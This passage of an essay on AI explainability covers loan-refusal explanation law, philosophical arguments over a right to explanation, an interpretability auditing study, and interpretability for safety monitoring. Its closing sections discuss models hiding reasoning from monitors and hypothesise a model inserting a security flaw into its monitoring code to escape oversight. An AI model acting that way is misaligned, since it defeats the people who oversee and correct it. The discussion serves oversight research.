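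Article 86 of the EU AI Act closes much of this gap. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even if a person takes part. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation has to cover the decision as well as the prediction, so the bank would also have to mention its 70% threshold if that was why a prediction of 62% led to a refusal.

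It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains the article, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. The exemption for systems already on the market also suggests a later start. A court may have to decide, and until then the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

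Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants specific reasons, at least on request. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not accept "you did not reach the qualifying score" as a reason. But the official commentary lets lenders name a factor, such as "length of residence", without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A refused applicant therefore learns where to look for a mistake, but not necessarily what to change or by how much.

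When Congress extended this duty in 1976, the Senate committee expected the reasons to help applicants correct mistakes and learn how to improve their credit. It also expected that having to put a reason in writing would discourage lenders from discriminating. This last effect is on the lender's behaviour, but it comes from the prospect of having to answer for a decision, not from anything the officer learns about the model.

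A legal right to an explanation can fail to help people even if companies comply with it. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a warning by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that the law may end up permitting poor automated decisions as long as people receive some explanation, even one they can't use to challenge the result. Edwards and Veale would put more weight on measures that improve the decisions themselves, such as assessing a system's effects before anyone uses it.

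### Does anyone have a right to an explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors should prefer an accurate system they can't explain to a less accurate one they can, if researchers have rigorously tested the more accurate system for the task. Doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories about how a treatment works have also turned out to be wrong, so London trusts careful trials more than explanations.

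Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability is a clear enough concept to demand. She also argues that people want it as a means to other ends, which they can often achieve more directly. A bank that wants to justify relying on a model can examine the model's track record. To check for discrimination, it can examine the training data and compare outcomes between groups. Krishnan allows that interpretability can help with such problems, but she sees no reason to treat it as the only solution or always the best one.

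In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people's interest in what she calls *informed self-advocacy* is important enough to ground a moral right to explanations. People spend much of their lives under institutions whose rules they did not choose. They need to know those rules to plan ahead, and they need to know how an institution applied those rules to them so they can object to mistakes and hold someone responsible.

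These arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. London mostly asks whether a doctor should use a tool, while Vredenburgh asks what an institution owes the people it makes decisions about. A patient who takes lithium can see whether it helps and stop taking it if it doesn't. When a bank refuses an applicant a loan, neither of them has comparable evidence, because nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. London's condition of rigorous testing is therefore hardest to meet for the decisions that applicants want explained.

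Krishnan's alternatives also work better for a bank or a regulator than for one applicant. An auditor might find that 2 in 100 refusals were based on mixed-up records, but an applicant would not learn from this that hers was one of them. If someone tells her the reason for her refusal, she can recognise the mistake because she knows her own history.

The strongest objection to a right to explanation is that it may make lending decisions less accurate, if banks have to give up opaque models to comply. Whether applicants lose out depends on how many errors they can correct. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 8 applicants in every 100 and a readable points card wrongly refuses 10. If the points card helps a third of those 10 get their refusals overturned, fewer than 7 wrong refusals remain. Overturning two of the 10 would be enough to match the opaque model, assuming applicants don't also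 persuade the bank to make bad loans. But many wrong refusals involve no error that the applicant could point to. She may belong to a group that usually defaults, and knowing this would not help her prove that she is an exception.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of a correctly recorded bankruptcy that she can't erase. Knowing why may help her plan, for example by waiting before she applies again, but many people would think the bank owed her the reason out of respect, even if it didn't help. Respect is hard to measure, and satisfaction surveys don't capture it, because a polite but false reason might please people more than the truth. An explanation may also be the wrong remedy. The title of the study by Binns and colleagues, *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, expresses a complaint that a better account of the percentage would not answer, though a conversation with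 someone who has the power to change the decision might.

### An audit that looks inside a model

Hullman and colleagues applied their framework to a simulated audit in which the auditor had to judge whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. They trained one small model on toxic comments from a public dataset and another on the non-toxic ones. For each test case, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue a piece of text.

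The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a pattern people can recognise. The language model Qwen3-14B described a feature in a sentence or two, based on texts that strongly activated it. Qwen3-14B then also served as the auditor. It received the original text, the continuation and the descriptions of the one to five most important features, and answered yes or no.

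With one or two features, Qwen3-14B was no more accurate than an auditor that saw only the texts. Its accuracy was 2 percentage points higher than that auditor's with three features, 3 points higher with four and 4 points higher with five. An ideal auditor would have achieved almost all of the possible gain with the first three. Qwen3-14B therefore left useful information unused, and Hullman and colleagues suggest training as one way to improve this.

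The result is weak evidence about human auditors, since none took part. The instructions also differed slightly, since only those given with features described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst. That difference probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because the same instructions brought no gain with one feature.

A gain of four percentage points would be modest for a loan officer, who decides about each applicant once. It could help an auditor much more, because she examines many outputs of the same model. Suppose she judges 54% of texts correctly, when guessing would get 50%. If her errors are independent and equally common for both kinds of model, her majority verdict on 1,000 texts from one model will be right about 99% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, because one misleading feature can distort many verdicts in the same direction. She would therefore need more texts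 or a better method to be that certain.

A correct verdict also doesn't repair the model. Hullman's blog post about this work, *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, suggests testing whether a fix based on the features makes the model less toxic on texts that weren't used to design the fix. By that standard, an explanation that leads to the right verdict but suggests no useful repair would help with auditing but not with debugging.

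### From full understanding to nearer goals

Some researchers have tried to go further and work out completely how neural networks produce their outputs. A recent estimate encouraged them. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its neurons' "poles" have one main job. A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles. Researchers had widely believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts more or less arbitrarily. Zvi considers the result important but warns that it does not mean interpretability will soon be solved. If the estimate holds, it would make networks more decomposable, in Lipton's terms, but nobody could yet follow how billions of weights combine the parts into an answer.

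Two leading interpretability teams have turned to more immediate problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would choose concrete problems and measure its progress on them. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to aim for a full account of a model's components and how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that this proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within about 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

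One reason for the change is that a model's output and reasoning traces may reveal less than they used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text could show some of what the traces leave out. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

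Companies also need explanations to investigate incidents in which models have done harm. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, the company has an ordinary fault to fix, but if it was trying to escape oversight, the company has to respond far more seriously. No explanation can change what the model already did. The investigation succeeds if it identifies a cause that the company can remove, and the model then behaves well when the company replays the situation.

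Monitoring is different because its purpose is to change what someone does next. A monitor's readings are advice to a person who has to decide whether to stop the model. The test for interpretability tools used in monitoring is therefore the same as for the explanations on the loan officer's screen. The tools have to help people catch more of a model's bad actions without raising so many false alarms that people stop paying attention.
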